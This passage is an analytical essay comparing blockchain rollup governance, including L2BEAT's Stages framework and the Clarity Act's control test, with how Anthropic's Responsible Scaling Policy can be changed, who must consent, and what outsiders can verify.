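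American lawmakers have tried to define control in statute. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, as passed by the House of Representatives in July 2025, would treat a blockchain as mature only if it met several conditions. One is that no person or group under common control has unilateral authority to change how the blockchain works or to direct 20 percent or more of the votes. FIT21, a 2024 bill with a similar test, passed the House but never became law.

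This test would catch some kinds of control better than others. A holder of 20 percent of the tokens could decide any vote in a DAO where 5 percent usually take part, so the limit is sensible there. But a council of 12 people, any nine of whom can rewrite every contract overnight, might pass because no member has unilateral authority and they are not under common control. L2BEAT's grade would at least show users that the council has this power.

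### Control is not safety

A rollup with a high grade may still run dangerous code. The auditing firm zkSecurity notes that the stages don't measure how complex the code is. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* (2025) agrees and warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe project at Stage 2. In L2BEAT's view, decentralization indicates security only if a team gives up control when the risk from its own people exceeds the risk from bugs. L2BEAT is working on a separate measure of code security, but finds it hard to review the audits of so many projects.

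This is a fair reply, but users who see only the stage may still mistake it for a safety rating. Buterin wants sites such as L2BEAT to show the proof system's audits and track record beside the stage. That would let users see whether a team had removed its override too early.

The stages also leave out some parties with control over users' money, because L2BEAT grades only the powers that a rollup's operators add. The trading network dYdX v3 had a Stage 1 grade even though its only currency was USDC, a dollar-backed token whose issuer, Circle, could have blocked withdrawals. By L2BEAT's figures, 41 percent of the value on Arbitrum One depends on additional parties.

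Even the 30 days users get to leave at Stage 2 may not be enough. *Beyond Stage 2* argues that leaving can be too expensive, that applications may restrict withdrawals, and that assets created on a rollup lack a secure way out. In October 2026, tokens created on Base made up $7.2 billion of the $14.9 billion held there.

### Applying the questions to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules that people enforce, so it has no upgrade key. The questions about change, speed and consent still apply, although outsiders can answer only some of them. The May 2025 version required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic to publish the new text before it took effect. Assuming that later versions kept these steps, the answers would be:

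| Question | What is public | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | The board | How directors voted, and how independent they are in practice |
| What can they change? | Any voluntary commitment, including the amendment clause | What exceptions or internal guidance apply |
| How fast? | After publication, with no minimum notice | When staff start working to a new text |
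| Whose consent do they need? | Nobody's outside the company's own structure; the Trust is consulted | Whether the Trust has ever stopped a change |
| Who can replace the people who decide? | Founders have a majority of general votes; the Trust elects some directors | The terms of the unpublished trust agreement |
| Do deployed models follow the rules? | Risk Reports and some outside reviews | Whether the reports leave out anything important |

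California's disclosure law hardly limits how quickly a material change can be made, because it allows the change to be published up to 30 days afterward. A Stage 2 rollup must give users at least 30 days before an unwanted upgrade takes effect.

The policy would not reach even Stage 0 on L2BEAT's scale, which requires a proof system. Anthropic uses tests and outside reviews to inform its decisions, but no automatic check can stop a release if the company disagrees with the result. Under Buterin's model, this could be reasonable for now, because letting a majority of independent people overrule a test for dangerous behaviour would be safer if the test were wrong more than about 7 percent of the time. But nobody knows the error rate of such tests, and colleagues on a company's board are not independent in the way the model assumes.

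Anthropic could improve its answers without better tests by publishing each proposed weakening 30 days before adoption and requiring the Trust's approval as well as the board's. Publishing the trust agreement would show who could remove the requirement for the Trust's approval.
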